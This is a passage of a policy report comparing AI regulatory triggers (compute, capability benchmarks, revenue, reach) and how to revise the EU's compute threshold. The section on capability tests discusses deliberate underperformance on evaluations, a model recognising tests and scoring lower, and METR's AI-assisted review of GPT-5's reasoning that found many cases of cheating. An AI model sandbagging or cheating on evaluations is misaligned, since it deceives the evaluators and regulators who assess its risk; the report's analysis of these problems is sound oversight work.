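Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU and the United States had no independent technical way to confirm the training compute that developers report. The AI Office can now demand documents, but it still needs something to check a developer's figure against.

Some inaccuracy is lawful. The Commission allows any method of estimation, provided that the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A true total of 10^25 FLOP could therefore appear in an honest report as

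10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24

If a developer reports compute between that figure and the threshold, the model's actual compute may be above or below the threshold. The developer must record its assumptions, so a regulator can at least see whether they all shift the estimate in the same direction.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both the hardware estimate and the 6ND estimate, and would use their geometric mean. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the average gap for models with public data, then

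√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

where a is the lower estimate. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues treat only an implausible gap, such as a factor of ten, as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Two estimates can therefore expose a grossly false report but can't settle a close case. Both also rely on the developer's own inputs, though a regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used.

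A regulator can also estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. If the scores are much higher than the reported compute would predict, the reported figure may be too low. But the developer may have better methods, and estimates of this kind, such as Epoch AI's, are rough. A regulator therefore has good reason to question the developer about an unusually high score, but the score alone is weak grounds for a fine.

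Cloud companies hold more direct evidence because they record chips, hours and network use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, and reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when customers weren't trying to disguise it. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and some developers own their data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act authorises the Commission to obtain cloud data. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company to confirm their compute figure.

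Employees may know things that no record shows, such as a training run the company never declared. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which bars retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law. China relies on informants to monitor mineral exports for much the same reason. Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate false reporting, since several people usually have to know about a large training run.

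Chips that count their own operations would make it harder to misreport compute, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that it would take another four years before enough of them are in use.

### How much avoidance there has been

There seems to be no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below a compute threshold. The closest thing to a finding is from Erben and colleagues, who in 2025 saw no evidence that combining models to hide compute would become common. This is weak evidence about other kinds of avoidance. Developers rarely publish their training compute. They also had less reason to avoid the threshold before August 2026, because the EU could not fine them until then.

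Training a model with less than 10^25 FLOP is not in itself evidence that a company was avoiding the threshold. A model with half the parameters costs roughly half as much to run, so a company with many customers may choose a small model just to save money. Other companies stay below the threshold because of their budgets. Inflection-2.5 may have been just below it, but nothing suggests that the threshold was the reason.

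Better evidence that companies deliberately stay under the threshold would be a plan that a company cut back after its lawyers warned about the threshold, or an unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP with few just above. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a plan, and their compute estimates are too rough to show whether models cluster below the line. The AI Office can get better figures, because even providers of general-purpose models below the threshold must generally document their training compute, and the office can ask for it. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt, but anyone can count their parameters, so the office would need only the amount of training data to estimate their compute.

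## Triggers based on capability, company size or reach

A capability-based trigger attaches duties to a model when tests or experts show that it can do specified things, such as give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A compute threshold relies on the size of the training run as only an estimate of what a model can do, and that estimate is getting less reliable as developers find other ways to improve their models. Some lawmakers have looked at the developer's revenue or spending instead, and a study for the European Commission has proposed counting a model's users.

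### The case for testing capability

The main argument for triggers based on capability is that risk depends more directly on what a model can do than on how much computation went into it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could also help terrorists develop toxins.

A capability trigger also stays accurate when training methods improve. If a developer learns to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold may no longer cover it, but a test of its abilities gives the same result. The trigger can therefore cover a capable model trained with little compute, provided that somebody tests it.

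Capability is still not the same as risk, which also depends on who has access to the model, what they want to do with it and how well society can defend itself. Other industries sometimes limit risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits ideal in theory, but think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base individual decisions on. They would use an acceptable level of risk to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. The USGS was able to replace its risk score with modelled losses in 2025 because it could estimate probabilities from decades of trade restrictions. AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters.

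### How the Joint Research Centre's proposal works

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but gives no method for measuring them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes one developed for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score and compares this with a reference model's score.

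Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test how well a model works as an agent, on software repairs and machine-learning projects. These two cost more to run, so the researchers would use only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-verified.

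To decide how much each benchmark should count, they ran the four cheaper ones on 33 models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of results that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can, which in this case was 69%. The sum is

score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

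where K is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, S on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and P on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with average results scores 0. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight only because results on it vary the least. After adjusting for this, the four benchmarks count almost equally, so a simple average would probably rank the models in much the same way.

The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model:

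2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights the result is 0.99, and that is where the line falls. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself.

This line sorts some models very differently from the EU's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52 and would escape, although its training compute is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, scores 1.83 and would be covered. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

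C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold.

Models closer to the line are harder to classify. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have been enough to reach 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues checked their ranking by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, to every result. The order of the models hardly changed, but errors of that size typically move a model's score by

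0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

which is more than twice Mistral Large's distance from the line. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are far enough from it for such errors to matter little.

The choice of reference model has a larger effect. GPT-4o was only an illustration, and by July 2025 Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, an early version of o1, the line would be at 2.79. Only two of the 33 models would reach it, and DeepSeek-V3 would not. Hobbhahn and colleagues let the regulator choose the reference, and therefore how many models to regulate, because the choice depends on law, policy and how much risk is acceptable.

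Most models wouldn't need all six tests. In the example, a result below 65% on MMLU-Pro would clear a model at once, and low results on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would clear others. This saves money, but a developer could avoid the class by having its model do badly on one cheap test. The procedure could also clear a model with poor general knowledge but exceptional coding skills.

The proposal also measures general ability rather than danger. None of the six benchmarks directly tests whether a model can help with a weapon or escape human control. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

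### Problems with capability tests

Bommasani and colleagues point out that capability tests need a model to test, so some duties triggered by them come too late. A regulator can hardly expect a developer to have followed a rule about training data if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies. Developers can test unfinished versions during training or extrapolate from smaller models, though Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive".

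Testing general ability takes little money or time compared with a large training run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. If all six benchmarks stayed within those limits, they would cost at most $6,000 and take at most 18 working days. Other capabilities take much longer to assess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

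Tests also become outdated, because a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart once they get nearly everything right. In the Joint Research Centre study, which used data from February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. More specialised tests have had the same problem. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

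Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore review the benchmarks, the cutoff score and the test instructions every six months. A capability trigger then needs updating about as often as a compute threshold. If the EU wrote the benchmarks into the AI Act by delegated act, each update would normally take three to six months to come into force, so some updates could be due for replacement almost as soon as they applied.

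A developer who wants a low score could train the model to do badly on certain tests, or run the tests carelessly. A faulty test run can also lower a score greatly when nobody intends to deceive. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last among the 33 models, behind many weaker ones, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. In the same data, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain this figure, and they call the data a proof of concept with many known failures.

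They propose several ways to deal with deliberate underperformance. The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test and forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations, and if the regulator got a much better result than the developer with the same method, the regulator's result would prevail. They also expect developers to avoid low scores because customers would see them. That is a good deterrent for a company that advertises its benchmark results, but not for models it uses only internally. If a trigger tests for a dangerous ability, a developer that escapes the duties by really removing that ability has done what the regulator wanted.

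A model may also recognise a test and do worse than it could, without any instruction from its developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to look for this in the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during its tests. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and the review works only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

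Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many did not comply. Company safety policies work similarly, because the company that sets a capability threshold usually also decides whether it has been crossed.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that tie safety measures to capability thresholds, mostly for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

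Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in its rate of progress, so that it achieves in one year what would otherwise take two. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely.

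| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report, covering events to 15 July | AI has sped up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress is about twice as fast as before; the company may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
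| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

An earlier METR paper, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

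The public version of the August report was more definite than the confidential one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

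The measurements were too uncertain to settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a doubling has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. An estimate that uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is progress without much help from AI. Even a precise figure from METR would therefore not have shown whether Anthropic met its own definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public findings and the policy that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

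Anthropic's decision to rely on expected progress partly addresses the objection that test results arrive too late. Benchmark results improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them acts late. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check much less. The filing doesn't name the future models or state how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. METR could not publicly discuss some of its evidence, including forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions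 leave the public with little of the evidence for the conclusion.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected most of the evidence, decided when it had met the threshold and controlled what METR could publish. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic could veto publication of a lighter review in October but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

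It is hard to tell which answer suited Anthropic better. Meeting the threshold commits it to more safety work, but a company about to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up. The safety work consists mostly of the company's own plans, such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for insider threats from people or AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If a law attached expensive duties and fines to the same threshold, a developer would have a much stronger reason to argue that a result of 1.97 falls below the threshold of two.

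### Revenue and spending

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to apply because companies keep audited accounts and a developer knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run. A revenue trigger also spares firms that can't afford compliance staff. Finance has similar rules. Bommasani and colleagues mention the extra federal scrutiny of US banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

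They nevertheless advise against using general measures of company size for AI. A small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may count as small by number of employees. A large company in another industry could also cross a size threshold while only experimenting with AI. The American state laws avoid this second problem because their $500 million revenue threshold applies only to developers that have also trained a model above 10^26 operations. But a new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train such a model before it earned any revenue, and the heavier duties would not apply to it.

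Spending on the training run is more closely tied to the model than company size is. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's law both included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Spending grows more slowly than compute, so a spending threshold takes longer to fall behind the frontier.

Spending is a worse trigger than compute, though, for a regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, because cheaper hardware and better methods both reduce the cost of reaching that level. Costs are also hard to compare between developers, because some rent their chips and others own them, and they may get different discounts or spread the cost over several models.

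### Reach

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) discuss a different kind of harm in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A chatbot that favours one side in politics, repeats gender stereotypes or gives wrong answers about climate change has little effect on any one person, but if millions of people use it, the small effects could together change what a society believes. The model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but think this kind of harm is almost certainly occurring already. Their evidence is examples rather than measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

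One proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, such as by typing a question. Reading an article that AI wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every internet user would count towards every major model's reach. Each month, companies that offer a model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a set number of requests. If a service doesn't require registration, the company would count IP addresses. The regulator would then add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it.

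Röttger and colleagues propose that only companies with thousands of users or more should have to report, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would probably count towards its systemic risk only once the model had millions of users. Because nobody knows yet how users are spread across models, Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the exact thresholds.

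They considered using public data instead. Downloads and internet searches are easy to count, but they don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys don't work well either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT without knowing which model answers them. The companies already have most of this information. The EU also has experience with user counts, since its Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

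A provider might try to keep each count low by spreading its users over several versions of a model. The Commission's guidelines would limit this, because they treat everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model.

The larger weakness is that a model has no reach before release. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research would have very few users to report, and Anthropic's threshold concerns that kind of research. Some of the EU's duties would also do little good, since protecting a model against theft, for example, doesn't make it less biased. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the regulator to demand monthly reports, although the Commission can already consider user numbers when it designates a model under Annex XIII.

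### The four measures compared

| | Training compute | Capability | Revenue or spending | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer knows the figure | Before training | Mostly after training | Before training, though spending is an estimate | After release |
| Cost of measuring | Low | Low for public benchmarks, high for dangerous or new abilities | Very low for revenue, low for spending | Low, since most companies already count users |
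| Ease of checking | Moderate; cloud records help | Good if outsiders can rerun the tests, poor for forecasts | Good for revenue, moderate for spending | Moderate; depends on companies' own records |
| Ease of gaming | Moderate; distillation or more computation at the time of use | Moderate; deliberate underperformance or weak test runs | Moderate; separate companies or accounting choices | Fairly low; splitting users between models |
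| Need for updating | Every few months | About every six months | Rare for revenue, about yearly for spending | Probably rare once the number is set |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. Company size is a sensible measure for a law that aims to spare start-ups, capability for one that aims to prevent misuse, and reach for one concerned with effects on society. A law with several purposes may need more than one measure. The practical differences in the table matter once the purpose is settled.

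### Compute first, capability tests second

A common proposal is to use compute as a first filter and then test the models above the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to determine whether the developer must add safeguards or pause. Heim and Koessler also recommend compute as an initial filter, and Recital 111 of the AI Act similarly calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. Filtering by compute first lets developers start protecting a model during training and reduces the number of models that need the slower tests.

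Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They think compute thresholds may work best as a first filter "if training compute thresholds are used at all". Some people who commented on a draft of their report called the thresholds necessary, while others asked for a firmer rejection.

Ansari summarises two critics of compute thresholds. Sara Hooker considers them short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Watson would replace them with a weighted combination of several factors that drive capability. Ansari would keep compute as a first check but add rules for how companies run their models. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method could also work without a compute threshold, because MMLU-Pro is cheap enough to serve as the first filter and most developers already run it.

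The strongest objection to the filter is that nobody tests the models it misses. If the regulator tested only models above 10^25 FLOP, it would never test DeepSeek-V3, which would have scored well above GPT-4o on the benchmarks. A first filter therefore needs a low threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have included DeepSeek-V3, and running the public benchmarks would have cost a few thousand dollars. A threshold that triggers every duty at once, like the EU's, has to be higher. Some of the disagreement over raising the 10^25 threshold is about whether further tests will follow once a model crosses it.

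Lowering the filter wouldn't fully answer Hooker's objection, because some capable models could still fall below it, especially those that use a lot of computation when they run. It would also give the regulator many more models to process. Cheap benchmarks could reduce that number before the slow testing for dangerous abilities began.

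## Writing a rule for revising a compute threshold

AI regulators can learn from past revisions of critical-materials lists only where the two cases are alike. The cases differ in who wants to be covered, how fast the market changes, how much data is public, and whether officials name items or set a numerical threshold.

### Which lessons carry over

In the United States and the EU, mineral producers usually want their minerals listed, while AI developers would rather stay below a threshold. Lobbying therefore tends to make the lists longer and the thresholds higher. The lesson from copper, that a regulator shouldn't recalculate for one applicant between reviews, holds in both cases because companies apply only when the new figures help them. China's export-control list is a better comparison for evasion, because exporters don't want their goods on it, just as AI developers don't want to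 cross a threshold.

Public comments are less useful for revising an AI compute threshold than for revising a critical-materials list. The USGS could ask commenters to find errors in its data because trade figures are mostly public. Only the developer knows how much compute it used, and it has little reason to correct an estimate that is too low. A regulator therefore has to collect compute figures itself.

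The three-year review cycle doesn't carry over, because training compute can grow 91-fold in that time. A fixed review date does, and missing it costs more. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a delay of eight months, like the USGS's in 2025, puts the threshold off by a further factor of

4.5^(8/12) ≈ 2.7

The practice of waiting for a second review before removing a material also carries over, and with reviews every six months, the extra wait is six months instead of three years.

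An AI regulator can only partly follow the European Commission, which publishes every input for materials such as magnesium and arsenic. The regulator can publish its method and its totals, but developers will object if it publishes their parameter counts and data sets.

Finally, a minerals list grows only when an official adds something, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models each year without any official decision. Cook and Wang's warning about spreading officials too thinly therefore applies more strongly to AI. Favouritism is a greater danger when officials designate or release models one at a time than when they raise the threshold, because a higher threshold helps every developer whose models fall between the old number and the new one.

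### Purpose and data

A regulator should state the threshold's purpose in terms that someone can later check. "Cover the 10 to 20 models trained with the most compute" is easy to check, while "reflect the state of the art" is hard. If the number of models covered falls outside that range, officials also know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Erben and colleagues also raise the possibility that the regulator mainly wants to learn what is coming. In that case, the threshold only has to catch the first few models to reach a new scale, and a short notification might be enough. If the law doesn't state the threshold's purpose, each side in a review can claim to be defending it.

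The regulator should also record why it chose the number, because the European Court of Auditors found that kind of explanation lacking for the EU's 2030 minerals targets.

Much of the data can be public even if individual figures are not. A regulator could publish how many models fall into each range of compute, how many it has assessed, and which released models a proposed change would add or remove. GAO wanted the last of these from the president when computer export limits went up. The hardware method is the less revealing of the two ways to estimate compute, because it uses chip utilisation, which Erben and colleagues consider less sensitive than a model's design or training data.

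The rule should also allow for the possibility that compute stops being a useful metric. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prepare to replace the metric as well as the number. The US had to do this for its export limits, and it took about seven years from the first suggestions to the new formula. A regulator can shorten this process by collecting benchmark scores alongside compute from the start, so that it has past data to compare when compute stops predicting capability.

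### Three ways to update the number

Erben and colleagues compare three methods, and companies can game all of them.

A *dynamic threshold* automatically follows the largest known training run, such as by staying at one tenth of its compute, so updating it requires no meeting or vote. But developers cannot know next year's threshold in advance, because it depends on what their competitors train. A leading laboratory can move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. For example, a company that sells four mid-sized models could lift the threshold above all four by announcing the compute of one enormous experimental model. The threshold also never falls, even when improved efficiency calls for a lower one.

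With *reviews at fixed intervals*, the regulator consults industry and technical experts once or twice a year. This leaves time to weigh evidence on risk and to check how many models the staff can handle. But because everyone knows the date, a developer can hold back a release or an awkward result until the review is over, publish selectively during the review, or start a run just before a lower threshold applies. A breakthrough the week after a review may also go unaddressed for months.

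Under *continuous assessment*, an expert body watches the field and proposes a change whenever it sees a need. Developers can't plan around a fixed schedule, but they can still influence the timing. A company might reveal an impressive capability to prompt a change that hurts a rival, without releasing the model that has it. The body also needs permanent staff and rules that keep it accountable, and a change can catch developers by surprise.

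Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the third method, a permanent body. It can follow the relationship between compute and capability as it develops, while a committee that meets twice a year reviews it only at those meetings. Its staff build up expertise, react faster to breakthroughs and have time to work with regulators abroad, which makes it harder for companies to seek out the country with the weakest rule.

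The European Commission has a standing AI Office, a scientific panel and the power to change the EU's compute threshold at any time, yet the threshold hasn't changed since 2023. A body that can act at any time can keep putting off a decision, so continuous assessment works better with a deadline. The expert body could monitor the field all year and be required to publish, every six months, either a new threshold or its reasons for keeping the old one.

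Erben and colleagues also suggest a minimum period between changes, to give developers some stability, and a non-binding forecast of the threshold's likely range, to help them plan training runs, which typically take two to six months.

### A worked example: one tenth of the largest known run

A dynamic threshold is the easiest of the three to test on past data, because it needs no judgement once the estimates exist. The thresholds and counts below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, taken from its August 2026 table where that gives a figure and from its mid-2025 list otherwise. The counts include every disclosed model at or above the threshold, whatever its age. They are minimums, because many models have no published estimate.

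| End of year | Largest known run (FLOP) | One tenth of it | Models covered by the one-tenth rule | Covered by a fixed 10^25 | Covered by a fixed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 8 | 28 | 4 |
| 2026 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 8 | 28 | 4 |

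At the end of 2025, the rule would have covered a manageable number of models, less than a third as many as a fixed threshold of 10^25. But its threshold would have moved in jumps, staying at half the EU's for 14 months and then rising tenfold between February and July 2025, as xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Of the 21 models covered at the end of 2024, only Gemini 1.0 Ultra would still have been covered a year later, even though the other 20 had not become less capable.

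Forecasts suggest that the number of new models under such a rule would stay fairly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) expected that, from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Epoch AI expected 11 in 2030, with a plausible range of 3 to 56, compared with a historical median of three a year. The calculation above finds seven in 2025, half the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, though models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no compute estimate and might have qualified.

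Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4, the largest estimate, "speculative", which it defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. If the true figure were four times higher, or 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and cover three of the known models instead of eight. If it were four times lower, GPT-4.5 would become the largest run, at 3.8 × 10^26. The threshold would then fall only to 3.8 × 10^25, which adds GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for a total of ten. The second-largest run limits how far the threshold would fall if the top estimate is too high, but nothing limits how far it would rise if the estimate is too low.

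Errors of this size happen. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later raised the estimate to 3.8 × 10^26, about six times higher.

The developer of the largest training run could lower the threshold by withholding its compute figure. In the mid-2025 list, Grok 3 was the largest run at 4.6 × 10^26, so the rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 and covered six models. Without a figure for Grok 3, the largest would have been Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold would then have been 1.5 × 10^25 and covered 19 models, including Grok 3. By withholding the figure, xAI could have put 13 more models under the duties, most of them its competitors'.

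The 2026 row has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, yet Epoch AI still gave Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run in September 2026. Its table has no compute estimates for the leading American models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If the largest runs have in fact kept to the trend, they would have reached this size by December 2026:

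5 × 10^26 × 5^(17/12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^27

One tenth of that is 4.9 × 10^26, almost exactly Grok 4's compute. The true threshold would then be about ten times the one in the table.

Developers may also have stopped making their largest runs much larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they have put a lot of computing power into experimenting with training methods. It also notes that testers didn't judge Grok 4 much better than GPT-5, although xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers a partial check by estimating the total computing capacity of five leading developers. No company can train a model with more computing capacity than it has.

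A regulator with access to developers' own records would avoid most of these errors, but it would meet another difficulty. If the threshold is always one tenth of the largest run, anyone can multiply it by ten and learn a competitor's secret. The regulator could round the threshold or base it on several runs. Erben and colleagues mention following the overall trend among frontier models for extra robustness. With the geometric mean of the five largest runs, for example, a fourfold error in one of them would move the threshold by only

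4^(1/5) ≈ 1.3

This also makes the rule harder to game, since one company would have to misstate several runs, or several companies would have to coordinate to misstate theirs. It doesn't help with efficiency, so a dynamic number is better as a starting point for a review than as the law itself.

### Events that force an early review

Six months can be too long to wait, so the rule should name events that trigger an immediate review. For example, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want governments to be able to halt large training runs, would let an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would add a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise.

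DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, may be such a case. It scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 about eight months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times as much. The compute estimates are rough, and the real gap could be much smaller, or larger. That is a good reason for such an event to start a review rather than change the threshold automatically.

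Other sensible events follow from the purpose of the threshold:

- The number of models above it exceeds what the staff can assess.
- A model below it causes a serious incident or fails a test for a dangerous ability.
- Repeated assessments find no serious risk in models just above it.

The third matters because developers will ask for it and it is fair to them. Erben and colleagues would treat consistently low risk as a sign that the threshold is too low, and would require careful documentation when assessments find significant risk.

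Each event that triggers a review should be something the regulator can confirm from its own tests or from records it can inspect. If a press release were enough, a company could start a review whenever it wanted one. The rule should also set a deadline for the regulator's decision. In the EU, a new threshold takes months to come into force, so the Commission would have to designate an unusually dangerous model individually in the meantime.

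### Overrides with written reasons

No formula will catch every model that matters, so someone needs the power to override it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU should use its version of this power on ESM3, a model for designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The argument is based partly on the kind of input and output ESM3 handles, which is one of the criteria the Commission must consider.

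The argument has some merit, since a chatbot and a protein model trained with equal compute don't pose the same dangers. But the type of data alone is a weak reason to designate a model, because many biology models handle proteins. A regulator designating this one should explain what it can do that the others can't, and why a narrow scientific model counts as general-purpose.

The American coal and uranium listings show that requiring a second agency's signature adds little protection if the president directs both agencies. Written reasons are a better safeguard, provided they address published criteria and the evidence for and against the decision. The three sentences in the final US notice of 2025 would not be enough. If the evidence includes instructions for causing harm, the regulator can withhold them and still publish its reasoning.

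An override should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the regulator renews it with new reasons. Without an end date, a model designated because it was exceptional in 2026 could remain in the class after hundreds of others have matched its capabilities. The same requirements should apply to overrides that exempt a model, because an unannounced exemption is worth more to a developer than a small rise in the threshold.

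### Release from duties

Regulators tend to think harder about how models enter a class than about how they leave it. Tellurium stayed on the US list even after the country became a net exporter of it, and a model that crosses a fixed compute threshold never leaves the class.

A higher threshold could release models from coverage automatically, as in the worked example, but then a dangerous model might be released only because someone else trained a bigger one. A safer rule releases a model only if it falls below the threshold at two reviews in a row and has passed the regulator's tests for dangerous abilities. The first condition prevents a model near the threshold from moving in and out of coverage every six months. The second adds little work if the regulator has already tested the model, although older tests may need repeating if better ways of drawing out a model's abilities have appeared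 since.

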